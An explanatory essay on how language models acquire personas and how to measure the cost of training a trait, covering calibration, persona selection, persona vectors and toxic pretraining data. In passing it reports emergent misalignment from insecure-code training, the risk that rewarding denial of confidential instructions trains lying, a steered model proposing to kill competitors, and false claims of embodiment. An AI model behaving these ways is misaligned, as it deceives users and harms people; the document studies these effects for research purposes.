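# Why some AI personas are cheap to train and others expensive

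## How a language model comes to have a character

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Companies build chat assistants from these networks, and the assistants have recognisable characters. For example, one may flatter users while another argues back. A *trait* is a lasting disposition that shows across many situations. A *persona* is a speaker with a consistent set of traits, values and style that a model can imitate. *The Assistant* is the persona that answers the user in a deployed chat model.

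Developers choose much of the Assistant's character, and some traits are far easier to produce than others. In one example, OpenAI's guide for developers gives its GPT-6 Astra model only the instruction "Talk like a pirate." before a question about semicolons in JavaScript. *Calibration*, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, is harder to train, though it sounds almost as simple. A calibrated model says "70 per cent sure" only on the kind of question where it is right 70 per cent of the time. Researchers have worked on calibration in language models since at least 2022, but the broad evaluations reviewed in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) find systematic overconfidence.

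Language models can be well calibrated, but this is a recent development, and recent models still vary a good deal. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) put 41 questions about financial documents to models from six companies. Given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave an average confidence of 98.5 out of 100 and got 83 per cent of its answers right, though part of that gap arose because the grader marked correct answers wrong when they came in an unexpected form. Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated on the same questions. When it gave a confidence of 90 or more, its average confidence was 94.5, and 95 per cent of those answers were right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The best two did about as well as the one human who took the test, and five did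 worse than a guesser who picks at random and claims 25 per cent confidence every time.

The comparison with the pirate is a little unfair. A pirate voice is mostly vocabulary and shows in every sentence, whereas calibration depends on the speaker's record over many claims. Prompting is also less reliable than it seems. RLHF Book's lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* ranks it as the weakest way to change a model's behaviour, one that gets "shockingly far, but not stable". Even so, the contrast suggests that traits may take less training when they are common in text. Films, novels and jokes contain plenty of pirate talk, but it is hard to find text in which a speaker attaches a number to each claim and turns out to be right at that rate. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model has learned how people express confidence,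 which is different from learning how often they are right when they do. Judging this explanation requires some account of how a text predictor acquires a character.

### Why a text predictor models speakers

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, on the assumption that the sequence comes from the same source as the training text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives this probability as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

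This formula doesn't mention speakers, but they matter to prediction because text has authors. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses the example of a sentence that sets out to give the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so the training text offers little to copy. To predict the next words well, a model needs some idea of what else a person who did believe it would think.

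Andreas tested this by training a network on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A believed one set of propositions, type B believed a different set, and the third type believed everything in both, contradictions included. Each of the 10,000 articles had one author and listed ten propositions that author believed. The articles carried no author labels. After training, a simple linear readout of the network's internal state partway through an article recovered the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy. The internal state also controlled what the network wrote. When Andreas started it from the average state for type-A articles, it produced type-A propositions 89 per cent of the time.

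The encyclopedia is a toy example, and Andreas concedes that real models infer who wrote a text less cleanly. But he also cites a 2017 result on real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found that a single unit tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. Setting that unit's value by hand made the generated reviews favourable or hostile.

The same mechanism lets a plain text predictor hold a conversation. A developer puts a short description of a character and some sample dialogue before the user's words, and the likeliest continuation is that character's reply. Shanahan and colleagues stress that the model does not settle on one character in advance, and they illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the model to think of an object, questions it, and has it reveal the answer. If the user then regenerates the last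 reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. On this view, the conversation so far likewise rules out some characters and leaves a range of others possible. Shanahan and colleagues also remark in passing that models play the knowledgeable assistant well because the training text contains many examples of such behaviour. This is the simplest form of the idea about abundance, and they offer no measurement for it.

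### The phases of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. It adjusts the network's parameters so that the network better predicts each next token in a huge corpus of books, news articles, code and forum threads. This produces a *base model*, which has no fixed character of its own and will continue a sermon or a quarrel equally readily.

Midtraining is the last part of pretraining. The task stays the same, but the dataset is smaller and more selective. Developers use midtraining for material that they want to influence the model more than ordinary web text does.

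*Post-training* is all the training that follows pretraining, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers assemble conversations with good answers, and the model learns to imitate those answers. It is still predicting the next token, but now in dialogues where one speaker is the Assistant.

In preference optimisation, a human or machine judge picks the better of two answers to the same request, and training then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, learns from these pairs without a separate scoring model.

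In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself. A program that checks the result, or another model acting as critic, might then score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can use this method without writing any answers, provided they have a way to recognise good ones.

Character training is the part of post-training meant to shape a model's personality and values. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, little published research on it existed as of mid 2026, so outsiders have few direct figures for what a given trait costs a developer.

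### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argues that pretraining gives a model a repertoire of characters resembling the real people, fictional figures and AI systems in its training text. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this account, one can predict what a chat model will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

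In its formal statement, *The Persona Selection Model* treats training as evidence about the Assistant's character. A base model gives some probability to each of many hypotheses, for instance that the Assistant is helpful, rude, or manipulative. Each training example pairs a request x with an answer y. It shifts probability toward hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer x with y, and away from those that predicted something else. Training still leaves a distribution over hypotheses, which the conversation narrows further. The question to ask about any training example is therefore "What sort of character would say y in response to x?"

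This helps explain some odd results. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained to insert security holes into code also expressed a desire to harm people. Someone who sabotages code unasked is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the examples make a malicious Assistant more probable. Training on the same answers doesn't have this effect when the request explicitly asks for insecure code, because an obedient character would give them too. In another experiment, a model that had learned archaic names for birds began to answer as if it were in the nineteenth century, and said there were 38 US states. Marks and colleagues draw practical advice from the same reasoning. A developer who wants the Assistant to keep its instructions confidential could reward it for refusing to disclose them or for denying that they exist. The denial is a lie, and Marks and colleagues expect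 that rewarding it would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general.

The account might have explained the opposite results just as well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so a model that stayed good-natured after training on it would also have fitted a story about who writes such code. A defender can answer that what matters is how the model changed from before training, and that the examples looked more like sabotage than carelessness. That seems partly right, but explaining results already known is weak support for the account, and predictions made before the experiment would be stronger support.

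Studies of models' activations give some support to the idea that post-training strengthens or weakens traits a model already has. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that raise or lower a trait when a researcher adds or subtracts them. Vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished model. *The Assistant Axis* reports a direction in several models that tracks the extent to which a model is acting as its default Assistant. Marks and colleagues point out that this direction exists before post-training.

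This account allows for new learning in post-training. No speaker on the web knows Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so post-training has to teach it, and the model then treats it as something the Assistant knows. Whether the account is complete remains open, as its proponents acknowledge. They also don't claim it is original. Shanahan's group and Andreas had already set out much of it. *Simulators* (janus, September 2022) had argued that language models are neither agents nor genies nor oracles, to use the terms of the blog Astral Codex Ten, and *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) had traced the assistant character to a badly underspecified starting point.

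If post-training refines a character from an existing repertoire, the contents of that repertoire should affect which traits are easy to train. Human-likeness is the extreme case of a trait that is easy to train. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion to the longer post, reports that Claude once promised company staff it would deliver their snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Human-like behaviour appears to be the default, and the company writes that it would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like.

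At the other end, the repertoire may barely contain some traits. Marks and colleagues list a few that a developer might want in an AI, such as comfort with being switched off or modified and ease with having no lasting memory. They say these traits seldom appear in fiction, where the AI characters that come to mind are HAL 9000 and the Terminator, and suggest explicitly adding characters with these traits to the training data. Their claim about fiction is based on judgement rather than a count, and it doesn't show how much harder a trait is to train when it is rare in text.

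### From abundance to cost

*Alignment fine tuning is character writing* argues that a base model instructed to play a vague persona falls back on crude stereotypes, and that producing a specific character takes a large amount of high-quality data. The general claim to be tested is that the more often a trait appears in the training text, the less additional training it takes to make the Assistant show it reliably.

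We can roughly estimate how many examples a trait needs by treating training as evidence about the Assistant. Suppose each training example is twice as probable from an Assistant with the trait as from one without it. If the base model initially assigns the trait a probability of one in ten, four examples make it more likely than not. Starting from one in a thousand takes ten examples, and one in a million takes twenty. The number of examples therefore rises slowly with rarity alone, since the one-in-a-million trait is 100,000 times rarer than the one-in-ten trait but needs only five times as many.

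Real training does not update this neatly, but the calculation suggests that if calibration were hard to train only because the base model gives it a low starting probability, a few dozen good examples should be enough. Years of work suggest they are not. One possible reason is that each example carries little evidence, since a single answer of "70 per cent sure" fits a calibrated speaker and a bluffer almost equally well. Rarity might then matter because it leaves few examples that distinguish the two, or the difficulty might come mostly from something other than rarity.

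The claim that traits common on the web are easier to train would be weaker if a trait nearly absent from the web took hold after a handful of examples, if a common trait stayed hard to train, or if adding text about a rare trait did not make it easier to train later. Anthropic's tool-calling syntax comes close to the first case, though a syntax is more a skill than a disposition. The training method could also turn out to matter more than the text. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues in which models that learn by imitating examples tend towards calibrated confidence, while methods that optimise a reward, such as DPO, induce overconfidence. If that holds up, a shortage of calibrated speakers on the web cannot fully explain why it is hard to train a model to say "70 per cent sure" accurately, because the training method is part of the cause.

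## How to measure what a trait costs to train

To claim that one trait is harder to train than another, we need a way to measure the difficulty. Three of the measures researchers have proposed are useful here: the number of bits of information that separate a persona from the base model's ordinary output, the number of examples needed to bring the persona out, and the length of the shortest program that makes the base model behave as required. These measures can rank traits differently. Most of the published measurements come from short prompts, toy networks and school mathematics, so any figure for a trained character is partly extrapolation.

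### Bits

The bit count starts from a simple picture of the base model as a weighted mixture of personas. *PICLe* (2024), which sets out a method for eliciting a chosen persona through examples in the prompt, uses this picture. The probability P(x) that the model gives to a text x is a weighted average of the probabilities that the individual personas would give it:

P(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + …

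The weights add up to one, and a persona's weight is its prior.

The KL divergence is the usual measure of how far a persona is from the whole mixture. It is the average number of extra bits needed to compress persona k's writing with an ideal code for the mixture instead of an ideal code for persona k. An ideal code for a distribution P uses log₂(1/P(x)) bits for a text x, so likely texts get short codes.

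A persona's weight puts a ceiling on the waste. No term in the sum is negative, so P(x) is at least wₖPₖ(x). The ratio Pₖ(x)/P(x) therefore never exceeds 1/wₖ, whatever the text, and the average of its logarithm can't exceed log₂(1/wₖ):

KL(Pₖ ‖ P) ≤ log₂(1/wₖ)

A persona that makes up an eighth of the mixture is at most 3 bits away. The limit is about 10 bits for a persona with a weight of one in a thousand, and about 20 bits for one with a weight of one in a million.

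These numbers are small, and they are totals for the whole text, however long it is. A novel in a one-in-a-million voice would waste at most 20 bits on average, less than three letters take up in a plain text file. Most of the waste comes in the opening lines, before the model can identify the speaker. If post-training only had to select a persona that the base model already contains, its rarity would hardly matter.

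The bound doesn't help with a persona that the mixture doesn't contain, because a weight of zero makes log₂(1/w) infinite. Other personas may still imitate it quite well between them, but if the imitation is imperfect, the waste keeps growing with the length of the text, whereas for a persona in the mixture it levels off. If the model's best imitation is off by a hundredth of a bit per token, the waste is 20 bits after 2,000 tokens, which is about the maximum for the one-in-a-million persona, and 2,000 bits after 200,000 tokens.

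Nobody can read these weights off a real model, which doesn't store a list of personas. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a bit count that a developer can compute from training logs and a held-out test set. Before training on each example, the developer records how many bits the current model would need to encode the correct answer. The finished model will still need some bits for a new answer, L on average, and over n examples that part comes to n·L. The excess description length (EDL) is what remains:

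EDL = (total bits for the n answers, each counted just before training on it) − n·L

Suppose encoding 1,000 answers takes 5,000 bits in total during training, and encoding a new answer with the finished model takes 4.9 bits. The finished model would encode 1,000 answers in 4,900 bits, so training has moved 100 bits of usable information into the weights. Random answers give a value near zero, because nothing learned from one helps predict the next.

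By the argument above, an ideal Bayesian learner that only had to pick out a persona of weight w would score no more than about log₂(1/w). A result in the thousands of bits would therefore suggest that training had taught the model something new, though it could also mean that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters, selects inefficiently. Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning simply conditions the base model on the training examples. They cite mixed evidence on whether post-training adds anything new. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining text, which fits the idea that post-training mostly selects. In another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch.

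Donoway and colleagues also point out that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training. A chat model that never contradicts its user may have a blunt persona at a very low weight or no such persona at all, and its behaviour before training may not show which. EDL is an average over the training distribution, so structure that helps only on rare inputs contributes little to it. A character trait that matters in one conversation in a hundred would register as few bits, however much a developer cared about it.

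Even a persona only a few bits from the original model may take a lot of training to reach. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, shows only some of the time, such as swearing or mentioning goblins in reply to an ordinary question. The target was the model's own distribution, restricted to replies that show the behaviour. If the behaviour has probability p, each of those replies becomes 1/p times as likely, so the target is exactly log₂(1/p) bits from the original model. Across the 21 tasks, this distance ranged from about 3 bits to about 17.

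Prompts and steering vectors stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model and stayed far from the target. Fine-tuning on genuine examples kept improving, but it needed about a million runs to match the other two methods, because someone first had to find those examples among the model's ordinary replies.

One task shows what went wrong with prompting. The model was asked what "get sandbagged" means, and the target behaviour was profanity, which appeared in about one in 18,000 of the unmodified model's replies. That puts the target about 10 nats (14 bits) from the unmodified model. With a carefully selected system prompt, the model's profane replies were about 25 nats from the target, so by this measure the prompt moved the model further away. When the unprompted model swears, it may do so while defining the phrase, whereas one sampled reply from the prompted model simply swore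 at the user. A developer who wants a foul-mouthed assistant may not mind, since matching the model's own rare replies is a stricter goal than producing a trait. Still, the result looks like the crude stereotyping that *Alignment fine tuning is character writing* criticises.

Xun and colleagues also tried two behaviours that take another model to recognise. One was falsely claiming to have a body, which happened in about one reply in 1,200 and so was only about 10 bits away. Every method did worse on it than on the main tasks, partly because these replies were much longer and divergence adds up over tokens. A persona's distance in bits is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to train.

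### Examples

A more direct approach is to count how many examples a model needs before it adopts a persona. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) does this for examples in the prompt and derives a formula for the number.

Call the target persona c and everything else c′. After the model has read a prompt x, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the speaker is c. In logarithms (natural ones from here on), it is a sum:

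log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first term on the right, b, is the prior log odds. It is negative for a persona to which the model assigns a low probability. The second term is the evidence in the prompt.

Models respond less to each new example, so the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, N. Earlier work found that a model's surprisal on the nth example falls roughly as n^(−α), and summing these terms from 1 to N gives a total proportional to N^(1−α). The evidence is therefore γN^(1−α), where the constant γ reflects how much the examples reveal about the persona.

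Steering with a persona vector, added at strength m, enters as one more term. If the model represents the persona as a straight line in activation space, the log odds rise by a fixed amount a·m whatever the prompt contains, so steering works like a change in the prior. Altogether:

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Converting log odds to a probability gives an S-shaped curve. The first examples change little, then the model's behaviour switches over a short range and levels off. The switch comes where the log odds pass zero. Without steering, that happens at

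N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

If α = 0.5 and γ = 1, then N* equals b squared. A persona with b = −2 has a prior of about 12 per cent and needs 4 examples. One with b = −6 has a prior of about 0.25 per cent and needs 36. The second prior is nearly 50 times smaller, but the second persona needs only nine times as many examples. Steering that adds two units of log odds would reduce the 36 examples to 16. The earlier estimate, in which each example doubled the odds, is the special case with no discount (α = 0).

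The number of examples needed to train a trait depends on how much evidence each example provides (γ), as well as on how rare the trait is. With α = 0.5, halving γ quadruples the number of examples. Starting from b = −6, the prior would have to fall from about 1 in 400 to about 1 in 160,000 to have the same effect.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, the model was given 1,000 statements and had to answer yes or no to whether it would say them. The in-character answer was yes for half of them and no for the rest, so a general bias towards "yes" wouldn't help. The prompts included up to 128 earlier questions with in-character answers. After fitting a, b, γ and α, the researchers checked the formula's predictions at steering strengths left out of the fit.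 For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and observed values averaged 0.98 for probabilities and was 0.97 for the crossover points N*.

The results held up fairly well on other models. Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B gave correlations of 0.98 and 0.97 for the probabilities, and 0.91 and 0.97 for the crossover points. Llama-3.1-70B also reached 0.98 for the probabilities, and it adopted the personas after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. On Llama-3.1-8B, narcissism had a later crossover than the other personas and responded less to steering. The researchers suggest that the narcissism examples carry a weaker signal, which is what a low γ means.

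The correlation of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because a curve with four adjustable constants will fit many S-shaped datasets. Predicting where the switch comes at a new steering strength is a harder test. A more serious problem for studying traits that take many examples to train is that Bigelow and colleagues deliberately chose datasets on which they expected the model to get close to 100 per cent within 128 examples. A trait that stays out of reach after thousands of examples could not have entered the main experiment. They also inferred b from the model's answers, not from counts of training text, so the results don't show that traits that are more common in the training text have a higher b.

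The personas are shallow, since a model can agree with a psychopath's statement when asked without behaving like a psychopath through a long conversation. At high steering strengths, the answers fell back to chance, and on another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. One of several explanations Bigelow and colleagues offer is that the model may not represent the concept at all, in which case no amount of steering would help. Like the bit count, the formula describes how to select a persona the model already has.

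The largest gap is that all of this concerns prompts, whereas developers train weights. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, give some reason to think the account carries over. They trained small networks from scratch on text from five artificial sources in equal shares, so the true prior for each source was one in five. Their Bayesian formula has separate terms for a source's prior and for how well the network models that source. When they fitted it to the networks' responses to prompts, the estimated priors were noisy but roughly equal, in line with the true ones.

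They then fine-tuned the networks on one source alone. A little fine-tuning moved the prior sharply towards that source and left the networks' knowledge of all five largely unchanged. Heavier fine-tuning changed that knowledge too. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning to shift the prior. Arora and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a real model when they compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training had made harmful behaviour less likely at the outset, but examples in the prompt could still bring it back.

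Light fine-tuning therefore seems to act mainly on b, which supports treating fine-tuning of this kind as selection. But a source that supplied a fifth of the training text is very different from a rare persona, and the toy networks were trained on only five sources.

### Program length

Counting bits or examples works best when the persona is already in the model. Program length can in principle also measure what is missing. This measure grew out of an argument over the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. Supporters pointed out that a thousand examples, a few extra parameters or a good prompt can turn a base model into a passable assistant. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more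 training. The two sides had no agreed definition of "knowledge" or "superficial".

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restate the question as one about program length. Take a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length in bits of the shortest program that can use the model and reaches the target:

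C(T at δ | θ) = the smallest length(P) such that program P, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T

The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks that would take a very long program from scratch take only a short one if the program can use a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot program length against score rather than setting a threshold for either.

No procedure can compute the shortest program in general, so the researchers built many programs and used the best ones as upper bounds on the minimum length. Some contained a compressed prompt, some contained compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them, and some contained a small set of extra weights. Prompts worked best in the shortest programs, training examples in medium-length ones, and extra weights in the longest. Program length thus gives a single scale for data, parameters and prompts, which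 supporters of the hypothesis had cited separately.

A program of only 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems on which none of the pretrained models scored above 30 per cent. Reaching 78.4 per cent took about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as many. The same presumably applies to character, so getting a model to show a trait in nearly all conversations could take far more bits than getting it to show the trait in most of them. A figure for how many bits a trait requires therefore means little unless we specify how reliable the trait must be.

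The comparison between training stages is more relevant to a developer. With a randomly initialised Olmo3-7B, no program scored above 1.1 per cent on the mathematics problems. With the pretrained version, the best score was 67.6 per cent, which required a program of about 5 million bits. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, scores levelled off only at around 50 billion bits, or 6 gigabytes. After post-training, scores were higher, and extending programs beyond about 10,000 bits improved them very little. Pretraining made good performance possible, and post-training shortened the program needed to achieve it by orders of magnitude.

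Part of that drop may be an artefact. The post-training data for both models included training data for the mathematics and instruction-following tests. The lengths are also upper bounds, so there might be a much shorter program that starts from the pretrained model, which would shrink the gap.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured mathematics, translation and instruction following, but no character traits. Applying their results to a persona is an inference, but a plausible one. Their instruction-following test checks whether a model follows rules such as writing only in lower case, which is fairly similar to writing in a pirate voice. For a trait, the task would be a set of conversations, and the score would be a rating of how well each reply shows the trait.

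Two things would make that harder than it sounds. First, the method averages the scores of single replies, and a single reply can't show calibration. Some scoring rules grade a single stated confidence against the outcome, but they also reward knowing more answers, so a short program might improve the score by making the model better informed instead of better calibrated. Second, the measurements are coarse. The Python script behind the prompt-based programs took up 3,704 bits by itself. By the mixture bound, a one-in-eight persona and a one-in-a-million persona differ by at most about 17 bits, a difference small enough to be hidden by the choice of variable names in the script.

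### The same persona in different units

We can use the formulas to calculate how rarity alone affects the amount of training a persona needs. The base model already contains all the personas in the table below, and they differ only in their prior. The last column gives the average number of samples needed for the persona to appear once, which matters for reinforcement learning because it can only reward answers the model produces.

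| Prior | Bits (at most) | Examples, if each doubles the odds | Examples, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5 | Samples until it first appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 48 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 20 | 191 | 1,000,000 |

A developer who can write good examples would barely notice the difference between the first row and the last, because writing 191 examples takes an afternoon. Without examples, the two rows would differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Whether a trait's abundance in text affects how much training it needs therefore depends a great deal on the training method.

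The table assumes that examples are informative, but examples of some traits carry little information. One line of pirate talk is almost enough to identify a pirate persona. It takes many more examples to tell a calibrated speaker from a bluffer who says "70 per cent sure" and is right only half the time. Even if the model can check whether each answer was right, one answer carries on average only about 0.12 bits of evidence in favour of the calibrated speaker. With a prior of one in a thousand, the model needs about 84 such answers to reach even odds, compared with 10 when each example doubles the odds. If later examples also count for less, as they did in the prompts that Bigelow and colleagues studied, the same calculation with α = 0.5 gives around 7,000. That figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether fine-tuning slows down in that way.

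Even 7,000 examples is few by post-training standards, and that estimate is based on the assumption that the model already contains a calibrated speaker to select. If the model can't tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong, more examples of calibrated speech will only teach it the phrasing. Training then also has to build that ability, which neither the mixture bound nor the formula for N* takes into account.

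## How the frequency of a trait in text shapes what the model learns

A base model can produce a calibrated or candid speaker only if its training text contained material to learn from. Measuring how much it contained is difficult because traits are harder to count than words. A search tool can find every "ahoy" in a trillion tokens, but rudeness has no fixed vocabulary, and a single document rarely shows whether its author is calibrated.

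### Counting a trait

A trait's total frequency is the share of all documents in which some speaker shows it. Its frequency in the Assistant's role counts only texts where somebody answers a question or helps with a task, and is the share of those in which the helper shows the trait. The two can differ widely for a trait like insulting people, which is common in comment threads and the dialogue of novels but almost absent from manuals. If post-training refines the kind of speaker who answers questions, frequency in the role should matter more than total frequency. The pirate persona is a reason for caution, because pirates on the web hardly ever explain JavaScript, yet a model needs little training to do so as a pirate.

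Researchers can estimate either frequency with classifiers. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) show how to find the role. They had a very large language model label sample web pages by topic and by format, with 24 categories of each, then trained much smaller models to predict the labels. The small models needed little enough compute to run over 200 billion tokens. One format is the question-and-answer forum, so a second classifier could look for a trait on those pages alone. Automatic clustering would not have found those pages so easily, because clusters of similar documents mostly followed topic and hardly reflected format.

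Classifiers make mistakes, and the mistakes matter most for rare traits. If a trait has true frequency π, the share of documents flagged is

flagged share = (hit rate) × π + (false-alarm rate) × (1 − π)

Suppose one document in 1,000 shows the trait, and the classifier catches 80 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag about 1.1 per cent of the corpus, and more than nine in ten of the flags will be wrong. Anyone who knows both error rates can solve for the trait's true frequency, π, but a small mistake in estimating the false-alarm rate changes the answer a lot.

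In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured how often left- and right-leaning documents appear in training data. They randomly sampled 473,837 English documents from the pretraining corpus of OLMo-3-7B, whose developer publishes its training data. Two language models together classified 3.84 per cent of the documents as left-leaning and 2.17 per cent as right-leaning. The true gap may be wider, because on a test set of news articles they missed 41 per cent of the left-leaning ones and 25 per cent of the right-leaning ones.

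The researchers then compared the text with the model's own opinions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. For each issue, the text's score was (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents supporting the policy and O the number opposing it. The model's score came from its answers to 239 statements, each presented 2,160 times in varied wording. Across the eight issues, the base model's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with those of its pretraining corpus.

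The correlation fits the idea that a model picks up dispositions in proportion to how often they appear in the text, but it rests on only eight data points, so the 95 per cent interval is wide (0.62 to 0.99). Agreement between different models' pretraining corpora also averaged 0.96, so OLMo's opinions would probably match another model's corpus about as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

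Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for sycophancy, humour, candour or calibrated confidence, either over a whole corpus or among helpers only. Some counts exist for habits of reasoning in mathematical text, but for most character traits, the claim that they are common on the web is still an educated guess.

### When persona vectors form

Another approach is to track how a trait develops during pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, by a team at the Swiss university EPFL, does this with persona vectors for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor.

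The vector comes from a contrast. The researchers write two descriptions of a character called Alex, one malicious and one kind, and have the model continue sentences about what Alex would do, for instance on finding a neighbour's wallet. A second model grades each continuation from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence, and the researchers keep only those that score above 50 on both. They record the model's activations at one layer while it writes, average them within each group and subtract:

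v = (average activation when evil) − (average activation when kind)

To steer the model, they add v to the activation h at the same layer as the model writes:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, μ is the typical length of an activation in the model, and c sets the strength. At c = 0.5, the push is half as long as a typical activation. The effect size is the rise in the trait score on 20 neutral prompts that were not used to make the vector.

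The team repeated this at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, which are copies of the model saved between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens into pretraining. Vectors became usable after about 0.22 per cent of pretraining, or some 13 billion tokens. Evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, but humour had barely formed by the end of pretraining.

In samples from the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens, the model steered towards evil proposed killing Alex's business competitors, which scored 89.5. When it was steered towards humour and asked how a refrigerator works, it produced a weak exchange about whether a freezer is really an icebox, which scored 39.6.

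The vectors seem to represent the traits. Random directions of the same length and vectors made after shuffling the labels "evil" and "kind" had almost no effect. The real vectors had three to ten times the effect of these controls.

The earliest vectors could still steer the finished chat model, even though their cosine similarity to the final vectors was only about 0.3 (identical directions score 1, unrelated ones about 0). During post-training, supervised fine-tuning weakened only impoliteness, and the later preference-optimisation stage weakened evil and sycophancy.

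The researchers also extracted the evil vector separately from character descriptions, dialogue and stories. The three vectors had pairwise cosine similarities below 0.5, yet each one steered the model in the other two settings. The model's representation of a villain in a story therefore overlaps only partly with its representation of a villain in conversation. If that holds for other traits, a trait's total frequency and its frequency in the role could both matter, because what the model learns from one kind of text is partly usable in another.

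Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with a different training mix, gave broadly similar results. The vectors already existed at its earliest public checkpoint, 210 billion tokens (1.4 per cent) into training, so its checkpoints can't be used to confirm the very early onset. Early vectors again steered the chat version, except that evil vectors extracted before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had been processed had almost no effect. Steering worked better for humour than it had in OLMo-3.

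### Abundance or simplicity?

The EPFL team thinks that when a trait emerges depends on "how prevalent and behaviorally simple it is" in the pretraining text. On this view, malice emerges early because it is simple and common online, and humour emerges late because it requires a sense of context that the model is still acquiring. The ordering is based on judgement, and the team leaves it to later work to establish which parts of the text cause a persona to form.

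The web is full of jokes, so if humour still forms slowly, frequency alone can't explain it. The obvious candidate for the other cause is humour's complexity, but four traits can't separate the effects of frequency and simplicity when the trait that forms first is supposed to be both common and simple. A better test would include a trait that is rare but simple, such as answering only in questions, and several that are common but difficult.

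The timings are also less comparable than they look. The researchers chose a steering strength for each trait that kept the text coherent, 0.3 for humour and 0.5 for the other three, and they steered humour at a different layer. The lower strength may explain some of humour's weakness. Continuations also stopped at 64 tokens, which leaves little room for a punchline. The method needs coherent text before it can extract any trait, so the timing for evil may mark when the model learned to write sentences rather than when it had read enough malicious text. The researchers acknowledge that the representations could have formed earlier.

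It is cleaner to keep the trait fixed and change only how much of it the model reads. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, did this with toxicity. They pretrained versions of a one-billion-parameter model on the same clean web text plus different amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the total. They then tried several ways of making each version less toxic. These are the average toxicity scores of its replies on one benchmark, from 0 to 100:

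| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10 per cent 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful replies | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering away from toxicity | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The model trained on 4chan data started out more toxic than the one trained without it, but it was less toxic after every treatment. Li and colleagues argue that more examples of toxic text give the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, one less tangled up with other concepts, so steering the model away from toxicity affects little else. Consistent with this, simple classifiers applied to the model's activations detected toxic text slightly better after training with 4chan. Steering worked best when 4chan made up 10 per cent of the training data, and less well above that.

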